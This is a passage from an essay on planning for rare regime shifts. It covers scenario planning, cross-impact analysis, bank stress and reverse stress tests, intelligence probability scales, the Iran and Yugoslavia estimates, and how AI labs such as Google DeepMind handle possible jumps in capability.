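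Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of which used probabilities, replies that managers never treat scenarios equally. They favour those that suit the company's culture or its hopes, and seeing a probability can lead them to consider a likely future they dislike. Someone who has to defend "30%" must also state assumptions that would stay hidden in a good story. A team can revise its probabilities as news arrives, and can estimate how much a given action would raise the chance of the future it wants.

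Millett has the better case on equal treatment, because "treat them all as equally likely" already assigns probabilities. If four scenarios cover everything, each gets 25%. If someone splits one of them in two, each now gets 20%, although nothing in the world has changed. The point about teams is stronger. Still, if two managers put the probability of the same licensing law at 5% and 60%, they have found a disagreement they would have missed by just calling the law "plausible".

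Shell also did not fully follow its own doctrine of using scenarios without probabilities. Wack writes that the A family of scenarios "emerged as the most likely outcome" in 1972, and that by 1973 the team considered the disruption certain and only its timing and size unknown. The best-known success of scenarios without probabilities therefore involved a shift that the planners were almost sure would come. Planners facing a jump in AI capability are rarely that sure.

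Millett would use probabilities if there is time and money for the analysis, the team is comfortable with Bayesian probabilities (degrees of belief revised as evidence comes in), and the company trusts numbers. These conditions all concern the company, and none requires evidence about the shift. Neither Wack nor Millett compares companies that used numbers with similar ones that didn't.

### Cross-impact analysis

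Cross-impact analysis calculates which events go together, where Shell's planners relied on argument. Two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised it, and the research institute Battelle turned it into software. Battelle's version worked like this:

1. The team picks up to 24 "descriptors", the trends and issues that matter to its question.
2. It gives each descriptor two to four possible states in a target year, and gives each state a starting probability.
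3. Experts fill in a matrix showing how each state, if it occurred, would raise or lower the probability of every state of the other descriptors.
4. The software uses the matrix to push each probability up to 1 or down to 0, which produces one scenario.
5. It groups the scenarios and ranks them by how often they come up.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a planner has three yes-or-no descriptors for 2028: a capability jump (40%), a strict licensing law (30%) and the collapse of a leading laboratory (20%). Experts say that a jump and a law each multiply the odds of the other by 4. A law also doubles the odds of a collapse. If an event does not happen, the planner divides by the same factor instead. A collapse has no effect on the other two.

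Suppose the program starts by assuming a jump. The odds of a law are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 4 gives 1.71, a probability of 63%. The program next settles the event furthest from 50%, so it rules out the collapse, which is still at 20%. It then rounds the law up from 63% to certain. Starting from each assumption in turn gives six runs.

| Starting assumption | Resulting scenario |
|---|---|
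| Jump | Jump and law, no collapse |
| No jump | None of the three |
| Law | Jump and law, no collapse |
| No law | None of the three |
| Collapse | Collapse only |
| No collapse | None of the three |

Three descriptors allow eight combinations, but only three came up. The planner has learned to prepare for a jump and a law together. But the counts are poor estimates of probability. "Collapse only" appears in one run of six only because one run assumed a collapse at the start. The results are also sensitive to the experts' guesses. If they had chosen a factor of 2 instead of 4, the law's probability would have reached only 46% in the first run, and the scenario would have been a jump without a law.

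The work grows quickly as descriptors are added. With 24 descriptors of three states each, the matrix has 72 × 69 = 4,968 cells, although experts can leave many of them at "no effect". A small company will get most of the benefit by filling in a matrix by hand for five or six shifts.

### Stress tests

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators needed to know whether banks could survive another one, but nobody could say how likely another crisis was. A stress test checks whether banks would survive without estimating that likelihood. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, writes one severe scenario, collects data on each bank's finances and runs both through its own models, so a bank cannot choose flattering assumptions. The 2026 scenario, to which the Fed assigns no probability, is a deep global recession in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial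 property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%.

The main result is each bank's capital ratio, which is its shareholders' capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 results, 32 large banks lose about $708 billion in total. Their combined ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2%, against a legal minimum of 4.5%.

In a normal year the test then determines how much capital a bank must hold. Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026) explains that larger projected losses mean a larger "stress capital buffer". In simplified form:

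buffer = (starting ratio − lowest ratio) + one year's planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

The buffer can't be less than 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8% in the test and its dividends come to 0.5%, its buffer is 4.5%. The minimum requirement is another 4.5%, so the bank must hold at least 9%, and the biggest banks must hold a further surcharge. People can disagree about the chance of a recession and still know how much capital the bank needs. In 2026, though, the Fed suspended this step while it reviews its models. It has kept the existing buffers until 2027, so the latest test changed no bank's requirement.

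A bank can pass a stress test and still be vulnerable to a shock the test left out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. The Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had rates falling, as they usually do in a recession. The bank was not yet included in the test, but those scenarios would have been a poor check on its main weakness. The Fed's 2026 scenario also has short-term rates falling, to 0.1%. The Bank of England (2025) instead chose a supply shock in which central banks raise rates. In the test, British banks' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11%, and no bank had to strengthen its capital.

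Regulators have started to include AI in their scenario exercises. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank was planning to war-game a full AI shock because of fears about jobs and failing businesses, and was considering whether to add the results to its bank tests. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI turmoil was one option for the next system-wide exercise, but nothing had been decided. The current exercise, on private markets, already assumes that AI valuations fall and AI development is held back. The Bank made a firmer commitment in November. Its 2027 test of banks' operations will include threats from advanced AI, mainly sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI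 stress test* (2026).

### Reverse stress tests

In a reverse stress test, a company assumes that it has suffered some damage and works out what could have caused it. In the strict form, it assumes that the business has failed. The European Central Bank (ECB) used a milder form in 2026, when it told 110 banks to assume that their capital ratio had fallen by at least 3 percentage points and to write a geopolitical scenario that would produce this loss. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) bases the choice of 3 points on past losses. In years when a European country's banks lost capital, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. The ECB did not say how likely such a loss is now.

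The banks came up with very different causes. About a quarter included a Middle East conflict, and others chose a wider war in Ukraine, a break in trade between China and the US, or tension over Taiwan. A single scenario from the regulator would have missed most of this variety. The ECB also found weaknesses in the banks' work. Some banks assumed they would keep expanding through the crisis, and several showed almost no strain on their cash despite the huge loss of capital.

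In their rescue plans, 59% of the 110 banks would cut or suspend dividends and 40% would sell loan portfolios or other assets. One bank can sell its loans at a fair price, but if dozens try in the same month, buyers will pay much less. No bank could have found this flaw by looking only at its own plan. Companies that depend on an AI supplier face a similar problem, since they may all plan to switch to the same competitor if that supplier collapses. The ECB will discuss individual weaknesses with the banks, and these weaknesses could affect some capital requirements, but the size of the loss in the exercise will not.

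A small organisation has the resources to use this method. Suppose the charity from the earlier examples takes in and spends $5 million a year and holds $2.5 million in reserve. It would run out of reserves and fail if, in one year, it lost half its income, or lost 30% ($1.5 million) and had to return $1 million in past grants. In 2022, a charity that relied on the FTX Future Fund could have seen, without any theory about crypto exchanges, that it would not survive if the fund stopped paying. Asking what else could drain the reserve might also have led it to consider a demand to return past grants.

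### Evidence that scenario work helps

Shell's reputation for foresight is stronger than the evidence for it. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, both former Shell staff, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), they report having "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments, including the oil crises of the 1970s, better than other companies. But they think scenarios about a specific project or country led to better decisions, and that global scenarios helped indirectly. Shell's leaders largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, and the company came close to shutting the team down at least three times.

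The team's later record is mixed. In 2007 it built a large model of the world's energy system. Within a few years, the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear accident had all departed from the model. But the team had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession, so it could present recession scenarios to Shell's executive committee within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. This is the best case in Shell's history for a separate track, because the team could respond quickly without having predicted when the crisis would come.

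Studies of many companies report larger benefits. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large firms by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, in which respondents said that foresight work had helped their own firms notice change and respond to it. In a 2018 study of large companies, Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum rated how well each firm's foresight practices matched its need for foresight in 2008, then compared the ratings with results in 2015. The best-prepared firms had profitability 33% above average and market value growth 200% above average. Poorly prepared firms did between 37% and 108% worse than average.

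The seven-year gap makes it less likely that good results in 2015 produced the good ratings, but well-run firms could still both earn more and invest in foresight. Suppose half of all firms are well run and earn 15%, the other half earn 5%, and foresight has no effect. If 80% of the well-run firms and 20% of the others have a foresight team, firms with a team earn 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13% on average. This is 30% above the overall average of 10%, close to the 33% in the study. Firms that went bankrupt or were bought before 2015 are also hard to include, and the study covers only one seven-year period, which began with a financial crisis.

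Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who uses scenarios. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) gave a strategy problem to about 250 management students, and those who worked through scenarios were less swayed by how the choice was worded. In a field experiment by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), experts judged long-range investments in their own field before and after using scenarios. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, cite this field experiment as evidence that scenarios lead people to more flexible strategies. These effects on judgement are real, but they don't show that a company that plans with scenarios will fare better in a regime shift. Vivid scenarios can also distort people's sense of what is likely.

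### Too many combinations

Some strategists think AI has made scenarios useless. IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), by the business professor Stefan Michel, lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to autonomous vehicles. Michel asked ChatGPT how many combinations they allow and got 16,777,239. The correct number of combinations of two or more is 2²⁴ − 25, or 16,777,191. Nobody can follow that many, so Michel concludes that companies should give up on scenarios and learn by using AI. He thinks scenarios suit a single big unknown, such as the price of oil.

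Even a very large number of combinations can be manageable. Battelle's 24 descriptors with three states each allow 3²⁴ combinations, about 282 billion, but its software sorted them into groups that a team could discuss. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, written after the 2008 crisis by a consultant with 25 years of scenario work, gives a smaller example. Three uncertainties with three outcomes each give 27 combinations, but these usually reduce to four or five because the variables depend on one another. Many combinations also call for the same response. The charity, for example, would respond to its main funder's bankruptcy in the same way whatever caused it.

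Part of Michel's objection still holds. To reduce 27 combinations to five, the planner has to know which variables move together. That knowledge comes from the old regime, and a regime shift can change those relationships. Experts who filled in a cross-impact matrix in 2024 could draw only on the AI systems and politics of that time. A reverse stress test depends less on such knowledge because it starts from the organisation's own accounts, which the planner knows. But it covers only threats, not the opportunities a jump in capability might bring. Trying out new systems, as Michel recommends, is a good way to find those, although it doesn't help the charity decide how large a reserve to hold.

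### How separate tracks fail

The most familiar failure is that managers turn the scenarios back into a forecast, picking the middle one when given three. Wilkinson and Kupers saw this at Shell, which moved to two scenarios from 1989. McKinsey's consultant saw it too but recommends at least four. Both rules come from experience and have had little testing. Either is better than "good, medium and bad", which ranks the scenarios on a single scale and so guarantees a middle one. McKinsey therefore advises building scenarios from at least two independent variables.

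Managers also ignore extreme outcomes. In 2001 one investment bank took a 5% fall in revenue as its worst case, and the downturn that followed was far worse. McKinsey's consultant made a similar mistake when oil was at $120 a barrel. He presented a scenario with oil at $70 and, when asked about $10, called it unnecessarily radical. The price soon fell below $50. A planner can check the range of scenarios by listing the worst shocks of the past 30 or 40 years and seeing whether the scenarios include anything comparable, though AI has a short history to draw on.

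Leaders sometimes reject the scenario that matters. In 2005 NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight, commissioned a 20-year strategy. Its planners wrote scenarios in which commercial and foreign space programmes became important. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, according to a study by a NASA insider that Chermack and colleagues summarise. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders replaced the planners' scenarios with their own, in which the centre stayed dominant. SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020. The rejected work still had some effect, since the centre gradually took up the idea of linking NASA with commercial partners.

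The opposite danger is that nothing depends on the result, so nobody objects to it. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on their assumptions or on how the scenarios had informed strategy. The researchers called this box-ticking. Only some of the firms could point to a changed investment or business model.

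Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, made investment funding depend on its scenarios. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) describes how about 25 of its executives started with 12 scenarios for 2040 and ended with three, which concerned a highly connected world, the rise of China and India, and unequal access to digital technology. From 2016 the company rejected any investment proposal that didn't show how it would fare in each of the three. This made managers use the scenarios, but it didn't ensure that the company had chosen the right ones. In 2020 the pandemic grounded much of the world's long-haul fleet. Rolls-Royce, which charges airlines by the hour for its engines, lost about £4 billion before tax and raised £2 billion from shareholders. Scenarios for 2040 were never meant to catch this, so a company also needs a reverse stress test for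 the next year or two. For Rolls-Royce, that test would start by assuming that its engines stop flying.

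## Unlikely events in intelligence analysis

In 1951, US intelligence officials discovered that people could read very different odds into an agreed phrase. That March, they published an estimate concluding that a Soviet bloc attack that year on Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow, "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was jolted, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

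Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One said 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had argued over the wording and settled on it without noticing that they disagreed about how likely the invasion was. A follow-up estimate that year repeated the phrase. The invasion never came, but that doesn't show who was right, since even an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

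### Kent's two rules

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for colleagues, Kent proposed a fixed scale for expressing probability in words. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant about 75%, "probably not" about 30%, and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5 points. Kent wanted readers to notice the chance that an unlikely event would still happen. If analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to shoot down an American spy plane by a certain date, they meant there was about a 25% chance that he would.

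Kent's other rule covered important events whose odds nobody could estimate. The analyst should call such an event "possible", with no modifier, so that the reader would know to make a contingency plan. This is the simplest form of a separate track, and Kent saw that it could fail if readers met so many trivial "possibles" that they stopped paying attention to any of them.

In practice, analysts could rarely decline to estimate. Kent describes officials who met a refusal by saying that they needed the figure for their planning and would otherwise get it from people who knew less. The agencies sometimes gave in but called the result "assumptions for planning". One set of tables showed how a foreign power might divide its nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built. The agencies printed a warning on it in red, forbidding anyone to use the numbers without the assumptions. A forecaster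 today might have the same worry about a date for AGI circulating without the condition it depends on.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers take only a general impression from a report, however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He never got the scale printed in the back of every estimate.

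### The American and British scales

US agencies now have to use such a scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, sets it out in a directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The table compares the scale's terms with those in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | British term | British range |
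|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

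Each American probability band starts where the previous one ends, while the British bands have gaps between them. A British analyst who thinks an event has a 7% chance, or exactly a 50% chance, has no matching term and must round the estimate up or down. The British term "realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's rule against putting an adjective in front of "possible".

Both scales are coarsest at low probabilities, where a planner worried about rare shifts most needs detail. Suppose a shift would wipe out the charity's $2.5 million reserve. The expected loss is $25,000 at a 1% chance and $125,000 at 5%, but an American analyst would describe both probabilities with the same words.

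A scale helps only if readers apply it. In one experiment, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the numbers appeared in brackets straight after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", compared with 32% with no guide. A link to the full table or a pop-up note helped little. A planner who uses verbal terms should therefore write the range next to the term every time.

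Some officials have wanted analysts to give only the number, which would be simpler still. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how a director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s asked why his analysts could not use percentages as weather forecasters do. The agency tried this in 1976, adding a letter to each percentage to rate the quality of the sources, but later dropped the scheme. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts avoided numbers because they thought numbers were hard to calculate and looked too precise. The analysts also worried that managers could use numbers to score their work, though a planner would see that as an advantage.

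### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 also separates likelihood, the chance that something happens, from confidence, which is how well supported that judgement is. You can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also put the chance of a licensing law by 2028 at 50%, but with low confidence, because a single committee vote could move your figure to 20% or 80%.

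American analysts are not allowed to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that a law is unlikely" sounds like a very small chance, though "unlikely" can mean as much as 45%. They could instead write, "Congress is unlikely (20–45%) to pass a licensing law in 2027. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we found only two comparable bills." British analysts also state, with each confidence rating, where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

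Analysts still find it difficult to distinguish likelihood from confidence. In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, complained that the same factors determine both and that most reports seem to default to "moderate" confidence. It gave the example of judging with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, which makes no sense because weak evidence can't support a 95% judgement.

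Putting a shift in the lowest band, "almost no chance", also takes good evidence, because it means being at least 95% sure that the shift won't happen. A planner who knows little about a possible shift, and so has low confidence, usually can't justify that rating just because the shift has never happened before.

### How agencies keep unlikely events on a separate track

Under ICD 203, analysts should lead with a main judgement and also assess alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could have a large effect. They should name signs that would make each alternative more likely. In effect, they assess the unlikely event separately from the main judgement.

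The British government generally includes a risk in its national assessment only if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). That threshold is a thousand times smaller than the lowest figure on the American scale. But planners can include the right kind of event and still badly underestimate its size. The public version of the 2017 assessment included a new infectious disease and allowed for up to 100 deaths from it, and far more from pandemic flu. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

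American analysts can use structured techniques, which are written procedures meant to make their reasoning visible and open to challenge. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes a dozen of them, including three that deal directly with regime shifts.

In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down their current conclusion and everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether it was once true but is no longer. During the 2002 Washington sniper attacks, for example, investigators and the public widely assumed that the sniper was a lone white man in a white van. Police eventually arrested two Black men, one of them 17, in a blue car.

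*What If analysis* works backwards like a reverse stress test, but from an event instead of a loss. The analyst assumes the event has happened and asks what must have occurred at each stage. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends it for unlikely events with large effects because it draws attention to what would lead up to the event. People who are told that an event has happened have to work out how, whereas those asked whether it will happen tend to argue about the odds.

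*High-Impact/Low-Probability analysis* suits an event that everyone considers unlikely and whose consequences few have thought through. The primer's examples include the fall of the Shah of Iran, the collapse of the Soviet Union and German reunification. The method does not require estimating a probability. The analyst defines the event and works out several routes to it, adding triggers such as a leader's illness or an economic shock. For each route, the analyst lists observable signs and anything that might prevent or soften the outcome.

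The CIA has also given conflicting advice. Its *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen cases since 1939, recommends working possible breaks into the main analysis. It attributes some surprises to pressure within agencies for consensus and a clean story, and to analysts' fear of raising false alarms. A separate paper on an unlikely event does not relieve that pressure if the main report still leaves out possible breaks.

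### An example: a government takes over an AI laboratory

Suppose the charity's researchers rely on an American laboratory's best model, and the charity's director wants to know what a government takeover of the laboratory would mean.

The first step is to define the event so that a stranger could check whether it happened: "Before the end of 2028, the US government decides who may use the laboratory's best model, or appoints the people who run the laboratory, for at least 90 days." A new safety law would not count, nor would a minority stake like the roughly 10% that the government took in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

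The next steps give routes, signs and ways out. Past takeovers of other industries help to make the routes concrete.

| Route | Precedent | Early sign | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state steals the model's weights, and Washington puts the laboratory under its own security control | In 1946 Congress put nuclear technology under government ownership | Officials demand clearances for laboratory staff | The laboratory accepts strict security rules first |
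| A war begins, and the president orders the laboratory to serve the military | Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War | The military asks for priority access | The laboratory signs a contract, or a court blocks the order |
| The laboratory cannot pay its debts, and the government takes control to keep it running | The government took over the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 | Suppliers demand payment in advance | Investors or a competitor buy the laboratory |

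The precedents show why the definition needs a minimum duration. The Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills within two months, so a similar case would not meet the 90-day condition. The government still controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac more than fifteen years after taking them over.

They also show that a takeover would not always hurt the charity. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept supporting mortgages after 2008 because the government had taken them over to keep them working. A rescued laboratory would probably keep serving its customers too. But if the government took over a laboratory after a theft or the start of a war, it might cut off outside users within days.

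The director can now estimate the damage without deciding how likely a takeover is. If a tenth of the charity's $5 million annual spending goes on work that stops without the model, then losing access for three months wastes 0.1 × $5 million × 0.25 = $125,000 and delays the work. In the war route there may be almost no warning, so the charity has to prepare its response beforehand. It could test a second supplier's model on its real work each quarter and keep its data in a form that both models can use. The same preparation would help if the laboratory went bankrupt and closed.

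Writing three believable routes to a takeover can make it seem more likely without any new evidence. Analysts can reduce this risk by writing down a rough probability before the exercise and asking afterwards which facts justify any change.

### Iran in 1978

In early 1977, the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that Iran was likely to remain stable under the Shah and had good prospects of "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s" (National Security Archive, 2019). In August 1978, after months of protests, the CIA concluded that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The Shah left the country for good in January 1979.

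*Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), a post-mortem commissioned by the CIA, covered the period from mid-1977 to 7 November 1978. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, later published it with his own reflections in the book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He thought that much of the failure was caused by analysts' certainty that the Shah would use force if the protests became truly dangerous. Since he held back, they concluded that the protests were not truly dangerous. Only the regime's collapse could clearly refute this belief.

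Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that the crisis is serious. The analyst thinks that in a serious crisis the Shah would hold back from a crackdown in only 10% of months, and in a mild one in 90% of them. A month goes by without a crackdown. The chance that the crisis is serious becomes

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

If the analyst had assumed that an ill and hesitant ruler might hold back half the time even in a serious crisis, the estimate would have been about 12%. Under the first assumption, a few more months of restraint would bring the estimate close to zero even as the protests grew. A key assumptions check is meant to find beliefs like this one. AI planners can make the same mistake if they assume that a laboratory would pause a dangerous model, and then treat the absence of a pause as evidence that its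 models are safe.

The main failure in Iran was in judging how likely change was. *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* refers to a CIA paper of August 1978 that suggested change was near, so at least one person had imagined it. There was also a failure of imagination, because few American officials took seriously the idea that clerics could lead a modern mass movement to power.

Officials disagreed about who was to blame. President Carter complained to his senior advisers about the quality of the intelligence on 11 November 1978, and *Policy Perception and Misperception* describes how the White House blamed the agencies rather than its own policy. A report for the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in January 1979 spread the blame more widely. Washington's attachment to the Shah had discouraged the agencies from collecting information on his opponents and had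 made policymakers less interested in hearing that he was weak.

In 1983 a CIA review panel reported on the hazards of forecasting a single outcome, using Iran and other failed estimates as cases. It found that analysts had repeatedly failed to recognise a change in kind when trends and precedents were of little use or actively misleading. These changes were regime shifts, and the analysts had assumed the old pattern would continue.

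### Yugoslavia in 1990

Twelve years later, analysts foresaw the collapse of Yugoslavia and said so bluntly. The Director of Central Intelligence's estimate *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990), dated 18 October, predicted that the country would stop functioning as a federal state within one year and probably dissolve within two. The US State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* quotes the estimate's main judgements. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and by the following spring the old federation was gone.

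The estimate was clear, but its forecast of violence was less accurate. The analysts expected bitter and lasting conflict between communities but considered a full-scale war between the republics unlikely. War broke out in Croatia in 1991 and in Bosnia in 1992, with Serbia heavily involved in both.

American policy hardly changed, and *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) gives several reasons. Some officials saw little connection between Yugoslavia and their own responsibilities, and they had more urgent work, since Germany had reunited two weeks earlier and Iraq had occupied Kuwait in August. Officials who knew Yugoslavia well found the message hard to accept. Many still thought about the country in Cold War terms, mainly as a buffer against the Soviet Union. The analysts also did not discuss how the United States might influence the outcome, and wrote that it could do little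 to preserve the country's unity.

The analysts imagined Yugoslavia's breakup and judged its likelihood well, but officials did not act on the estimate. It is less clear whether acting would have helped. If the analysts were right that outsiders could not hold the country together, continuing to support its unity was a poor policy, but a better one would have needed a different aim, such as limiting the war. The estimate gave officials no such options. An AI planner who warns a board about a supplier's collapse should include a decision that the board can take that day.

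Neither case shows how often such warnings are wrong. Investigators write post-mortems about surprises and rarely about governments that survived a year of protests. The CIA's 2013 training aid has the same weakness, because its advice to look out for odd events and stray data comes from cases that ended in a surprise. Similar oddities must have appeared in many countries where nothing followed.

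### Tests of structured techniques

Intelligence agencies widely teach structured analysis, but there is very little evidence that it leads to better judgements. Most of the careful testing concerns a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

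David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). About 50 working analysts judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from the same information. Half had just been trained in the technique and used it, while the other half worked as they liked. The trained group was better at telling which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate.

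Correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards with simple arithmetic helped much more. Many analysts gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. For example, if someone gives four competing explanations 40%, 35%, 25% and 20%, the total is 120%, and dividing each by 1.2 brings them to about 33%, 29%, 21% and 17%. The researchers used a more refined version of this correction and then averaged several analysts' answers, which together cut the average error by 61%. A small team can do the same with a spreadsheet. However, the task had a known correct answer, and no one knows the correct probability of a government takeover.

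Indirect evidence supports the first step of What If analysis. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more specific explanations for an event when they were told that it had definitely happened than when it was merely possible. Imagining that a shift has already happened should therefore help a team find routes to it. The experiment doesn't show that the team will judge the shift's likelihood any better, and they may judge it worse. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), many raised the probability of so many futures that the total came to well over 100%.

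Welton Chang and colleagues argued more broadly in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018) that the techniques usually push judgements in one direction, although people can err in either. An exercise that makes analysts take unlikely events more seriously will help those who ignore such events but worsen the judgement of those who already worry about them too much. An organisation therefore needs to know which mistake its staff tend to make, but few keep the records to find out.

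In a pilot comparison, intelligence reports that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, which offers some support for them. Wider coverage is useful in a separate track that aims to avoid missing something. But nobody seems to have run a good controlled test of High-Impact/Low-Probability analysis itself, or of whether officials who read such an analysis prepare any better. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) still urges governments to analyse more extreme scenarios because trends have become less reliable. This argument is reasonable, but it is based on logic rather than a record of results. Analysts' probability forecasts have been tested much more, including in forecasting tournaments.

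### Long-range scenarios and AI

The best-known official scenarios came from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates. From 1997 it published a *Global Trends* report about every four years, covering the next 15 to 20 years. The 2012 edition separated its main trends from a list of eight "black swans", which included a severe pandemic, a collapse of the European Union and a solar storm. The 2021 edition described five scenarios for 2040 without assigning probabilities to them.

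One scenario in the 2017 edition described a "global pandemic of 2023" that cut travel and slowed trade. The real pandemic came three years earlier, in 2020. As with Yugoslavia, analysts had imagined the event, but governments that read the report were still short of masks and tests. When a scenario is set years ahead and read by many departments, none of them has a specific task to carry out.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote the series, as part of a plan to shrink her office. The office said the draft of the next edition had broken its analytic standards and promoted a political agenda. Gabbard's office went further than the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center, who had only replaced the scenarios they disliked.

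The agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment*, a public report to Congress, covers a much shorter period than those scenarios and is not meant to replace them. The 2024 edition warned that AI and other technologies were spreading faster than governments and companies could set rules for them, and that breakthroughs in combining them could quickly produce new threats. The March 2025 edition presents AI mostly as a contest in which China aims to overtake the United States by 2030. This forecasts a trend in a rival's strength, but it gives planners no scenario for a sudden jump in capability, no signs for recognising one, and no estimate of how likely it is.

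## How AI strategists treat regime shifts

The US intelligence agencies' public threat assessment has no scenario for a sudden jump in AI capability, but AI laboratories, research groups and policy institutes have written many. Most of these organisations either leave regime shifts out of their main forecasts or describe them in scenarios, and few give them a probability.

### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

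*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort grow. Google DeepMind has been unusually open that the plan could not handle a large jump in capabilities relative to those inputs.

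The assumption allows AI to improve at any speed in calendar time. Suppose a model gains 10 points on a test each time research effort grows tenfold, which has been taking two years. If AI systems take over the research and effort grows tenfold in two months, the model gains 10 points in two months. Progress is twelve times faster, but the gain from a given increase in effort is unchanged. Shah and colleagues think such an acceleration is plausible. They want AI systems to do more of the safety work so that precautions speed up too, but this would not help a parliament that needs a year to pass a law.

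If AI capabilities improve continuously, the laboratory can test its safeguards on current models, correct its mistakes and prepare for the next few increases in scale. If arbitrarily capable systems could appear at any time, adequate protection would become impractical. The plan can still work despite sudden improvements if they are rare, each is confined to a narrow ability, and none takes a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

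When thousands of researchers work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems, and after a breakthrough on one, the others still limit overall progress. Katja Grace and colleagues looked for historical exceptions and found several technologies in which some measure had jumped by more than a century's worth of earlier progress. Since they had searched widely, Grace concluded that such jumps are rare.

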